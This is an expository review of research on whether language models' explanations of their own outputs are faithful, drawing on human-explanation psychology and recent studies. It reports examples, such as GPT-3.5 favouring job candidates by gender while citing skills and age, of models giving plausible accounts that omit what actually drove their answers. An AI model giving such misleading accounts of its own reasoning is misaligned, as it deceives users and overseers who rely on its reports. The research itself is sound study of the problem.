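# Research on human explanation and the faithfulness of AI self-explanations

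## Self-explanations, faithfulness and the question at issue

A self-explanation is an AI language model's account, in ordinary language, of why it produced its own output. Anyone can get one by asking the model "why?" The reply usually reads well, but it may not describe what actually produced the output, and researchers have tried many ways of testing whether it does. Older research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another gives some reason to expect that satisfying explanations and accurate ones will not always be the same.

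Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate the problem with two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age. A model gives them opposite verdicts, which points to age as the cause of the difference. Suppose the model's explanation of the second verdict discusses chest pain and the ECG but leaves out age. The explanation might be entirely medically sound, but the person who asked for it would still be wrong about what drove the verdict and would probably guess wrong about the next patient.

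Those patients are hypothetical, but Mayne and colleagues also give a real transcript of such an omission. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to predict from 1994 US census data whether a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000. The model answered yes. Its explanation covered her occupation, hours, age range and vocational degree, as well as the pay gap between men and women, but not her race or marital status. The answer changed to no when the woman was Black and divorced and everything else stayed the same. Because both features changed at once, this pair doesn't show whether race, marital status or the combination made the difference. Depending on the model, only 5% to 15% of explanations were bad enough to mislead all five of the other models that Mayne and colleagues used to predict the answers. On average, the explanations made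 those predictions better.

### How a model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into long lists of numbers called hidden representations. Each layer of the network transforms these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same prompt can therefore get different answers on different runs, so a single changed answer like Sonnet's is weaker evidence than it looks. Mayne and colleagues checked this by rerunning two of their models many times, and found that randomness accounted for only a minority of the failures.

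A language model generates its verdict on a patient one token at a time, and it generates the explanation of that verdict the same way, with no separate mechanism to record how the verdict was reached. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) concludes that genuine introspection is unlikely, since the explanation comes from the same process as the prediction and the model has no access to information about that process. This probably goes too far. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each new token draws on the hidden representations at earlier tokens, so some of the computation behind the verdict is still available when the explanation begins. But nothing in the procedure forces the explanation to draw on it, and general medical knowledge is enough to write a good paragraph on why someone might call a patient high-risk.

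The timing of a model's explanation matters. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this writing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A model can also explain its answer in the same reply, as when a prompt asks for a verdict and an assessment together, or afterwards, when the user asks why it gave that answer. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey, distinguishes reasons that a model generates along with a response from post-hoc explanations of a response that already exists.

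The timing of an explanation affects whether it can have influenced the answer. Tokens that precede the answer feed into it, so a reasoning trace may have helped produce the answer, but an explanation that follows the answer cannot have done so. Order therefore matters when one reply contains both the answer and the explanation, and Mayne and colleagues randomized it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that asking for the explanation first affects how accurate the model's predictions are, so the asker may get an explanation of a decision that the model would not otherwise have made.

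*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts reasoning traces as one form of self-explanation. It is safer to distinguish reasoning traces from explanations addressed to the user, because they serve different purposes and can differ in quality. Mayne and colleagues compared the two in the Qwen 3 models, whose traces anyone can inspect. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, yet the explanations helped other models predict Qwen's next answers more than the traces did.

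### What "reporting the computation" can mean

An explanation can name the parts of the input that mattered, or it can describe the steps inside the network. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, sketch a model as a pipeline $x \to h \to y$, from input through hidden representations to output, and they test the two kinds of claim at different points along it. To find out whether some part $\tilde{x}$ of the input mattered, they delete it and measure how far the output moves:

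$$d\big(M(x),\ M(x \setminus \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model and $d$ is some measure of the difference between two outputs. In one of their examples, a quiz question about the first US president includes the hint "B", and they remove the hint to see whether the answer changes.

To learn about an internal step, they leave the input alone and overwrite a hidden representation in the middle of the run with the matching one from a different input $x'$:

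$$d\big(M(x),\ M(x;\ h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x'))\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ the position of the token. They might run "Paris is the capital of" and splice in a representation from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes, that spot in the network carried information on which the answer depended.

An explanation can make a true claim about the input and a false one about the model's steps. "The second patient is older" is about the input, and comparing the two patients supports it. "I scored each risk factor and added up the scores" is about the steps, and comparing patients can at best rule it out, because many different procedures would give the same verdicts. A claim about the input may be all someone needs to know what to expect with the next patient, but a claim about the steps is more useful for predicting how the model will behave in circumstances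 that nobody has tried.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses language-processing systems in general. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Jacovi and Goldberg coined neither term, and traced "faithful" in this sense to a 1985 paper. They objected that researchers kept conflating the two properties. Agarwal and colleagues applied both terms to self-explanations, but changed the definition of plausibility slightly, to coherence with human reasoning. "Plausibility" is now used in both senses, and studies measure it in different ways. Some ask people to rate explanations, while others compare the model's explanation with one that a person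 wrote.

An explanation can persuade people, and even help them, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imagined system that highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the ones with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can judge only whether it matches their own idea of good reasoning.

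Plausibility would be some evidence of faithfulness if plausible explanations tended to be faithful. Establishing that requires a test of faithfulness that does not rely on people's impressions, and such tests have not found a dependable link. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose edits to an input that would change their own decision. Larger models' edits were more faithful, in that they more often did change the decision, and more plausible, in that they focused more on the evidence people would pick out. However, a prompt that guided the models with a rationale made the edits more human-like but less faithful.

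A correct answer is not much better evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of models in clinical decision support, reports that they can answer correctly while citing reasons that did little to produce the answer. Of the symptoms the models cited, 19.2% had driven the answer. For anatomical findings, the best category, the figure was 31.8%. Giving the same explanation every time is also weak evidence, since one system in the study was highly consistent but scored low on faithfulness.

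Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the computation and so loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which inputs. This matters for self-explanations because a few sentences cannot mention everything that influenced an answer. Some omissions are unavoidable, but omitting the cause that changed the answer is a serious fault. Researchers have not settled how to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

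An explanation can be sensible and unfaithful at once because it can justify a decision without describing how anyone reached it. Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, distinguish justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good, from explanation, and Miller (2019), in *Explanation in artificial intelligence*, adopts the distinction. The paragraph about chest pain and the ECG may be a good justification of the heart verdict, and a doctor can check it against the patient's chart without knowing anything about the model. But it can mislead an asker who takes it for an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing rationale, and believes that the system reasoned that way. They write that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case in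 that situation.

### Miller's review and the question it raises

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, posted the review in 2017 and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. Miller thought that most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, so he surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences to give them a firmer basis. The review has four main findings. First, people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle needs to hear about the eight legs, not the eyes. Second, people pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and their biases influence the choice. Third, probabilities matter little to them, and a statistical generalisation does not satisfy them unless it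 comes with a cause. Fourth, explanation is social. It passes knowledge from one person to another, and the explainer shapes it to fit what they think the other person already believes.

Miller wrote this for designers of explaining systems, before today's language models existed, and makes no forecast about self-explanations. Any prediction about them has to be derived carefully, because those designers have an advantage in finding the causes of a decision. Miller describes this as, in many cases, the easiest part of the problem, since the underlying models make the causes accessible. The hard part is choosing which causes to give and presenting them. A language model explaining itself may do this fluently without having found the causes of its decision.

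Miller's review describes explainable AI as an agent revealing the underlying causes of a decision. But Miller also notes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuasion could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause, so a less likely but more convincing explanation may be the better one to give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, draws on Miller to argue that plausibility is best seen as an incentive of the explainer, and that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

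The question is whether Miller's account predicts that self-explanations will satisfy askers rather than report the computation. The four findings alone do not settle this. In the case of the two patients, "because the second one is older" is short, answers the contrast the asker has in mind, and is faithful. An explainer who knew the cause and had ordinary human habits of explanation would say that. An explainer with the same habits who did not know the cause would give whatever reason usually sounds right, such as chest pain. Agarwal and colleagues offer a reason to worry about the second kind of explainer: models learn from human text and then from human feedback on their replies, and both teach them to produce what people find coherent.

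Five kinds of evidence bear on the question. Experiments on people show what they offer and accept as explanations. In behavioural tests, researchers change a model's input, or plant an influence in it, and compare the explanation with what happens to the output. Researchers can also measure steps inside the model that such tests cannot distinguish. Training experiments, in which researchers reward a model for pleasing people or for describing itself accurately, come closest to testing what would cause a gap. Studies of users can show whether people who are satisfied with an explanation understand the model any better for it.

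## What studies of people show about giving and accepting explanations

Contrast, the first of Miller's four findings, is appealing partly because a difference between two outcomes is easier to explain than a single outcome. Age is enough to explain why two heart patients got different verdicts, but explaining either verdict alone would involve everything that went into it.

### Facts and foils

A why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is the alternative the asker has in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave out the foil. One of Miller's examples is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the asker expected her to leave the door closed, but a bad one if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do that too. Most of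 the philosophers Miller cites think people are good at guessing the missing foil from wording and tone.

Lipton turned the idea into a rule, the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Elizabeth's being hot doesn't meet this condition in the air-conditioning case, because it is part of both histories. Lipton added that a contrast makes sense only if the fact (P) and the foil (Q) have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out.

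Germund Hesslow had reached a similar view earlier, though Lipton seems not to have known his work. Hesslow argued that we always explain a difference between objects, namely why an object $a$ has a property $E$ that the members of a reference class $R$ lack. If $R$ changes, so does the explanation. He held that the best explanation highlights the most differences between $a$ and $R$.

Miller illustrates all this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by these features:

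| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The number of legs, eight against six, is enough to answer "Why a spider rather than a beetle?", but it may not help with a different foil. Flies and beetles both have six legs, two wings, compound eyes and no stinger, so the only possible answer to "Why a fly rather than a beetle?" is the number of eyes, five against two. The number of eyes doesn't distinguish a bee from a fly, so the answer there has to be the stinger or the wings. Explaining why the program called something a spider, with no foil, would require listing all of its features.

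The table also shows two limits of the rule. Spiders and beetles differ in every column except the stinger, so the Difference Condition allows four answers to the spider question and gives no way to choose among them. Also, a difference in the table need not be a cause of the label. If the program told spiders from beetles by their wings alone, "it has eight legs" would be true of the spider and would satisfy most askers, but it would be the wrong explanation of the label.

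Some experimental evidence supports the idea that explaining makes people look for contrasts. In a study Miller describes, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The people describing robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that set one category apart from another.

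The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that not every why-question has a foil. They list three sorts of contrast: why an object has one property rather than another, why it has a property when some other object has a different one (as in the question about the heart patients), and why it has a property now when it had a different one before. But they also recognise plain-fact questions, which ask only why an object has a property. They argue that people ask these out of curiosity, and that a proper answer traces an unbroken chain of causes leading up to the fact. Their objection narrows the claim about contrast without overturning it, because they agree that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. Lipton's own analysis also supports the narrower claim. He showed that if a bare "Why P?" is read as "Why P rather than not-P?", answering it would mean giving all the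 causes of P, which hardly anybody wants.

### Which causes people pick

The philosopher N. R. Hanson imagined several people explaining the same road death. The physician blames multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a faulty brake, and the town planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. They could all be right. Even a short story contains far more causes than anyone would want to hear. The psychologist Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, and it contained more than 20 events and 30 causes.

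That story comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Miller summarises. Mr Jones drives through a yellow light, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car and kills him. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they were members of his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They were more likely to undo the route if they had read about the unusual route, and the departure time if they had read about the early departure. They did not simply choose the least probable event in the story. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to sympathise with the teenager's family instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done. So the choice depended partly on what was unusual and partly on which family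 the participant sympathised with.

Hilton and Slugoski's abnormal conditions model is a theory of explanation built on an idea similar to the "if only", though an "if only" is not quite an explanation itself. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but "because of faulty seals" is the better explanation because oxygen is there at every launch, while most shuttles do not have faulty seals. The explanation is again a contrast, with the normal launch as the foil. Hilton later pointed out that the oxygen was a known cause and the seals only a likely one, so people do not simply choose the cause they are surest of.

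People also prefer causes that somebody intended. Hilton and colleagues tested this with stories about an accident caused by ice on a road. The ice came from a person deliberately spraying the road, a person accidentally spilling water, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. This preference can lead people to look past an abnormal cause to an earlier one. If a man dies from poison in his dinner, people may accept the poison as the explanation until they learn that someone put it there to kill him, and then cite that act instead.

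Judgments of blame also seem to affect which causes people name. McCloy and Byrne gave people a story about a man who gets home too late to save his dying wife after making several stops, all of them under his control. Participants were more likely to name as causes the stops they thought inappropriate, such as going for a burger, than the more respectable ones, such as visiting his parents, even though a stop's appropriateness has no effect on how long it takes.

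All these preferences lead people to omit causes that influenced the outcome, but they don't by themselves lead people to fabricate, that is, to cite something that had no influence. For example, someone who mentions the seals but not the oxygen has left out a cause without saying anything false.

### Explanation as conversation

Which cause people pick also depends on who is listening. Hilton argued in 1990 that an explainer first works out why something happened, then conveys it to another person to fill a gap in what that person knows. Because this second stage is conversation, Hilton expected explanations to follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice had proposed for cooperative conversation.

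Grice grouped these rules under four maxims. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or lack sufficient evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the other person needs and no more. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Mentioning the oxygen to someone who asks about *Challenger* satisfies the maxim of quality but breaks the maxim of quantity, since everyone already knows there is oxygen in the air.

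Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust their explanations in this way. In their experiment, as Miller describes it, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report covered George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner, who was actually one of the researchers. Some participants believed that the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew neither. Their explanations differed in each case, as they picked out something abnormal that they thought the partner had not heard.

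This is the best evidence in Miller's review that fitting an explanation to the listener doesn't have to make it less true. The explainers all drew on the same report, so two partners might have heard very different explanations of the fight, but neither would have heard an invented cause.

Listeners assume that speakers are following the rules of conversation. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Some participants also received irrelevant facts about David. These made their predictions less extreme in both directions, as though they assumed the facts were relevant. In a later study, the researchers told participants that the facts had been picked at random, and the effect disappeared. Adding irrelevant causes to an explanation can therefore make the real cause seem weaker.

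The same trust can mislead people. Dodd and Bradshaw gave participants an account of a vehicle accident that contained false presuppositions. When the account came from a neutral bystander, people later recalled the presuppositions as facts, even if they had seen the correct facts beforehand. They did not do this when the account came from one of the drivers.

### What makes people accept an explanation

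The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people accept an explanation more readily if it agrees with what they already believe, cites fewer causes and accounts for more of the facts. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested the effects of citing fewer causes and accounting for more facts with stories such as that of Cheryl, who is tired, has put on weight and feels sick. She might be pregnant, or she might have mononucleosis and a stomach virus and have also stopped exercising. Participants preferred pregnancy, a single cause that explains all three symptoms, whether the researchers asked how good the explanation was or how probable it was.

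The problem with this result is that the pregnancy may well be more probable. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) pointed out that if the four conditions are about equally common, having three of them at once is less likely than having one. The participants in the original study had given estimates that, multiplied together, made the three-part explanation less probable than the simple one, so they could have been choosing by probability alone.

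Lombrozo separated the two with made-up diseases on a made-up planet. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% said that the single disease was the most satisfying explanation. Another 144 students learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided condition, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms ($D_1$), and 610 and 620 had the other two ($D_2$ and $D_3$). If the diseases are independent, then

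$$P(D_1) = \frac{50}{750} \approx 0.07, \qquad P(D_2 \text{ and } D_3) = \frac{610}{750} \times \frac{620}{750} \approx 0.67.$$

The pair of diseases was therefore ten times as likely as the single one, yet 39% of the students in this condition chose the single disease. That is only seven of 18 students, but the same pattern appeared in all eight conditions. As the simple explanation became less likely, fewer students chose it, though still more than the probabilities warranted. On average, they chose as if they had initially thought it about four times as likely as the complex one. Most could do this kind of multiplication when asked to in a separate question.

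In a third experiment, Lombrozo showed students the aliens in batches, with the test results visible, so that they had to judge for themselves how common each disease was. When the simple explanation was ten times less likely than the complex one, 41% chose it. When the students later estimated the frequencies, those who had chosen the simple explanation even though it was less likely overestimated how common its disease was. When it was half as likely as the complex one, they estimated on average that 19% of the population had the disease, compared with 8% among those who had chosen the complex explanation. The true figure was just under 7%. Because their other estimates were reasonably accurate, and nobody overestimated this disease when the odds were more favourable to the simple explanation, Lombrozo concluded that the choice had probably distorted the estimate. If so, people who accept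 an explanation may later remember the evidence as supporting it more strongly than it did.

In the fourth experiment, Lombrozo told the students how many aliens had both of the other diseases, so they did not need to multiply. Only 17% chose the simple explanation, compared with 61% of the students who had seen the same odds without that number. People seem to rely on simplicity when they cannot easily tell which explanation is more probable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider the possibility that people assume diseases are rare and therefore expect one disease to be more likely than two. That expectation is reasonable for real diseases, but people who ask for an explanation rarely have the frequencies they would need to check it.

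The preference for simplicity is not universal either. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strongest in problems like Lombrozo's, where one or two causes must account for two separate effects. It was modest when the choice was between one cause and two causes that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. In an older experiment by Leddo and colleagues, which Miller reports, people also preferred the longer explanation. Asked why Fred went to a restaurant, participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry". The longer explanation makes a better story, but it cannot be more likely, since Fred is hungry in both cases.

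### People explaining their own choices

In all of these experiments, the experimenters supplied the causes. Slugoski's participants had a police report, and Lombrozo's had a list of diseases. People may choose badly among causes they are given, but they know what those causes are. When people explain their own choices, they may not know the causes at all, and studies of selection cannot show what they do in that case.

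Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people give plausible reasons for their choices even when they don't know the real ones. In the best-known case, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. By Lipton's rule, the knit or the weave could not explain why someone chose one pair over another, because both were the same in all four pairs.

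In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and those who had learned that pair were more likely to say Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. Some of these reasons may have been true, because if 10% would have said Tide anyway, the word pair made the difference for only about half of those who said it.

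People also made the opposite mistake and cited influences that had made no difference. Students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In the terms used for the *Challenger* example, the shoppers' silence about position was an omission and the students' complaint about the saw was a fabrication. Both groups believed what they said, which satisfies the first half of Grice's maxim of quality, but they broke the second half because they lacked evidence for it.

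Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits to these studies. The shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Where a cue was one of several causes, people might have been right to say that another mattered more. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They did not claim that people could never report accurately, and allowed that someone who had been coached and told to pay attention might do better than a shopper questioned without warning.

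Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), were harsher. They called the review of earlier research selective, and argued that the data do not hold up once one allows for demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about what the researcher expects. A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics discussing the stocking case have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and have mistaken reasoning and retrospection for introspection. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt softest without knowing why it did. This may defend introspection, but anyone who wanted to know what led people to choose that pair, or which pair they would choose if the order changed, would still need to know about its position.

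Another weakness of the stocking study is that it compares groups. It shows that position influenced many shoppers but not which ones, so it can't prove any individual's answer wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

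Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have suspected something brought the total to no more than 26%. When they missed a switch, people explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Independent raters, who did not know which trials involved a switch, found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a switch if someone tried it on them.

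Some explanations were certainly false, as when a participant who had picked a blonde said they chose her for her dark hair. Others clearly described the original choice. For example, someone holding the photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Many, such as that she had a nice face, could apply to either photograph. The share of provably invented reasons is therefore smaller than the share of switches that people missed.

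Johansson told the British Psychological Society (BPS) that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch and were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) likewise describes the effect as persisting when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account. The effect depends on people having no reason to be suspicious, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have caught the switches if they had been told to look for them. The experiment shows that people can produce reasons just as fluently when the reasons cannot be true, so a listener who goes by confidence and detail will not be able to tell the difference. It does not show that people's everyday reasons are false, since in ordinary life the photograph in your hand is the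 one you chose.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought was widely cited but not being developed further. Nisbett and Wilson also offered a theory of where people's reasons come from, which the choice blindness experiment does not. They proposed that people consult their general beliefs about what causes what. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people they most disliked had not been present.

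If that is right, an outsider with the same general beliefs should give the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. They varied five things about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how much each of the five things had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such things would influence them. The two groups' answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For three of the four judgements, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the actual effects, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility.

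These correlations call for some caution because each compares group averages for only five factors and could miss an individual reader who knew what had swayed her. A different statistical analysis of the same data suggests that participants had some access to what had influenced them. Adair and Spinner also objected to using the similarity between participants and observers as evidence, since this leaves the test confounded, as the two could agree either because both were guessing or because both knew.

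Even so, the comparison with outsiders led Nisbett and Wilson to a stricter standard for self-knowledge. A person's report has to be more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation. The fourth judgement, intelligence, shows why accuracy alone is not enough. The readers' reports matched the true effects almost perfectly, presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem clever. Their correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.98 for people who had never seen the file.

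## What the account implies for a machine that explains itself

A machine that explains its own output may or may not have information about what caused it, and Miller's account implies different things in each case. The machine could be like Slugoski's participants, who had a police report in front of them when they explained the fight, or like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who had no information about why they had picked one pair of stockings over another. The case in which the machine has this information is simpler.

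### An explainer that knows the causes

Let $C$ be the set of actual causes of an output. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) takes its definition of an actual cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, one thing is an actual cause of another if both happened, the effect would not have happened had the cause been different while certain other facts stayed the same, and the cause has no unnecessary parts.

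An asker with a foil in mind needs only a subset $D$ of the causes in $C$. Miller defines this subset with a formal version of Lipton's Difference Condition. A cause of the fact belongs to $D$ if a different value of the same variable could have helped to bring about the foil. In the arthropod example, when the foil is a fly, a bee's stinger and four wings belong to $D$, but its six legs do not, because flies also have six legs.

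The asker already knows some things, $K$. In Miller's formal version, a cause can serve as an explanation only if the asker was unsure about it beforehand. People also rarely give more than one or two causes, so the explainer picks a small set $S$ from what remains:

$$S \subseteq D \setminus K \subseteq D \subseteq C$$

($D \setminus K$ means everything in $D$ that is not in $K$.) An explainer who works this way will nearly always leave out some of $C$ but can never cite anything outside it, so selection does not lead to fabrication as long as the explainer starts from the right $C$.

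Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, draw the same distinction for language models. They call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. In their example, from an earlier study, GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, chose between two applicants for a nursing job: candidate A, a 54-year-old man, and candidate B, a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, the model preferred B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred A 70% of the time. None of its explanations attributed its choice to gender. One explanation for choosing B cited B's problem-solving skills, and one for choosing A cited A's age and experience.

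Those skills and ages were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain why the preference reversed. For that contrast, $D$ contains only gender. An explainer that selects well may leave out most causes, but it has no reason to leave out the only one that explains the contrast. Miller's account therefore doesn't justify the omission in this example. The example doesn't show that the explanation was fabricated, because age and skills may have had some influence in each version.

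### One refusal, two askers

The same decision can have two true explanations with nothing in common, as a made-up example shows. A lender's program gives an applicant two risk points for an income below £30,000, two for debts above £10,000 and one for a missed payment in the past year. Applicants with three points or fewer get the full loan, those with four get a smaller loan, and those with five are refused.

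Ana has all three problems, so the program refuses her. Each problem is an actual cause of the refusal, because if she had lacked just one of them, she would have had at most four points and received an offer. She had expected the full loan, and her financial adviser had expected a smaller one.

| | Ana | Her adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why refuse rather than give the full loan? | Why refuse rather than offer a smaller loan? |
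| Actual causes ($C$) | Income, debts, missed payment | Income, debts, missed payment |
| Causes that separate fact from foil ($D$) | Income, debts | Missed payment |
| Already known to the asker ($K$) | Income | Income, debts |
| Explanation ($S$) | Debts | Missed payment |

Removing either the low income or the debts would leave Ana with three points and the full loan. Removing the missed payment would leave her with four, which is too many for the full loan but few enough for the smaller one. Ana knows what she earns, but she doesn't know that the program counts a £12,000 car loan she guaranteed for her brother. Her adviser has seen her income and debts but not her payment record.

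When a program gives two people different explanations, that is not in itself evidence of unfaithfulness. Ana and her adviser each got the answer that suits their question, though they might suspect the program of making up reasons if they compared notes. If Ana gets out of the guarantee, she will qualify for the full loan. If she had received her adviser's answer instead, she might have waited a year for the missed payment to drop off her record and still been offered less than she wanted.

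The adviser could also have asked why the program refused Ana but offered a smaller loan to Ben, a client with the same income and debts. Miller distinguishes this from a "rather than" question, in which the foil is hypothetical and the explainer has to work out what would have produced it. Here both outcomes happened, so the explainer can compare them directly. Someone could also ask why two versions of a system treated the same applicant differently, and the right answer may be that the rule changed.

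The explainer can be wrong about $K$, since it has only its own beliefs about what the asker knows. If the program wrongly assumes that Ana knows about the guarantee, it may leave out the one fact she needed, which is a harmful omission but not a fabrication.

### What silence means

The loan example also shows a disagreement about how to read an omission. Luo and colleagues take an explanation to imply that any part of the input it does not credit is irrelevant. On Miller's account, an omission implies much less, because the explainer may have left out a cause that the asker already knew or that did not bear on the foil.

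Luo and colleagues apply their stricter reading through a procedure called the removal wrapper. They get an answer and an explanation from a model, use a second model to delete everything in the question that the explanation didn't credit, and give the edited question to the first model in a fresh conversation. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, measuring the correlation between how much each part of the question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87. The method deals with omissions by changing the answer to fit the explanation. It doesn't target fabrications, since anything the explanation credits stays in the question whether or not it affected the answer.

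If the lender applied the same procedure to Ana's explanation, it would delete her income and missed payment and score her again on her debts alone. She would have two points and get the full loan. The procedure would reverse the decision even though the explanation described it correctly and answered her question well. This isn't an objection to using the procedure in the nursing case, where nobody wants gender to influence the decision. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination has good reason to treat leaving out a factor as denying that it mattered, but a test that does this will count explanations as unfaithful for being selective, as human explanations ordinarily are.

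Ordinary askers may also infer more from what an explanation leaves out than the explainer intends. By Grice's maxim of quantity, people expect to be told everything they need, so Ana could reasonably conclude that nothing else stands in her way. If she clears the debt but loses some overtime and misses another payment, that conclusion won't hurt her, because she still has three points. It could hurt her if she had wanted to know what would happen to her next application under a stricter rule. Miller warns designers to consider what people may wrongly infer from an explanation that is literally correct.

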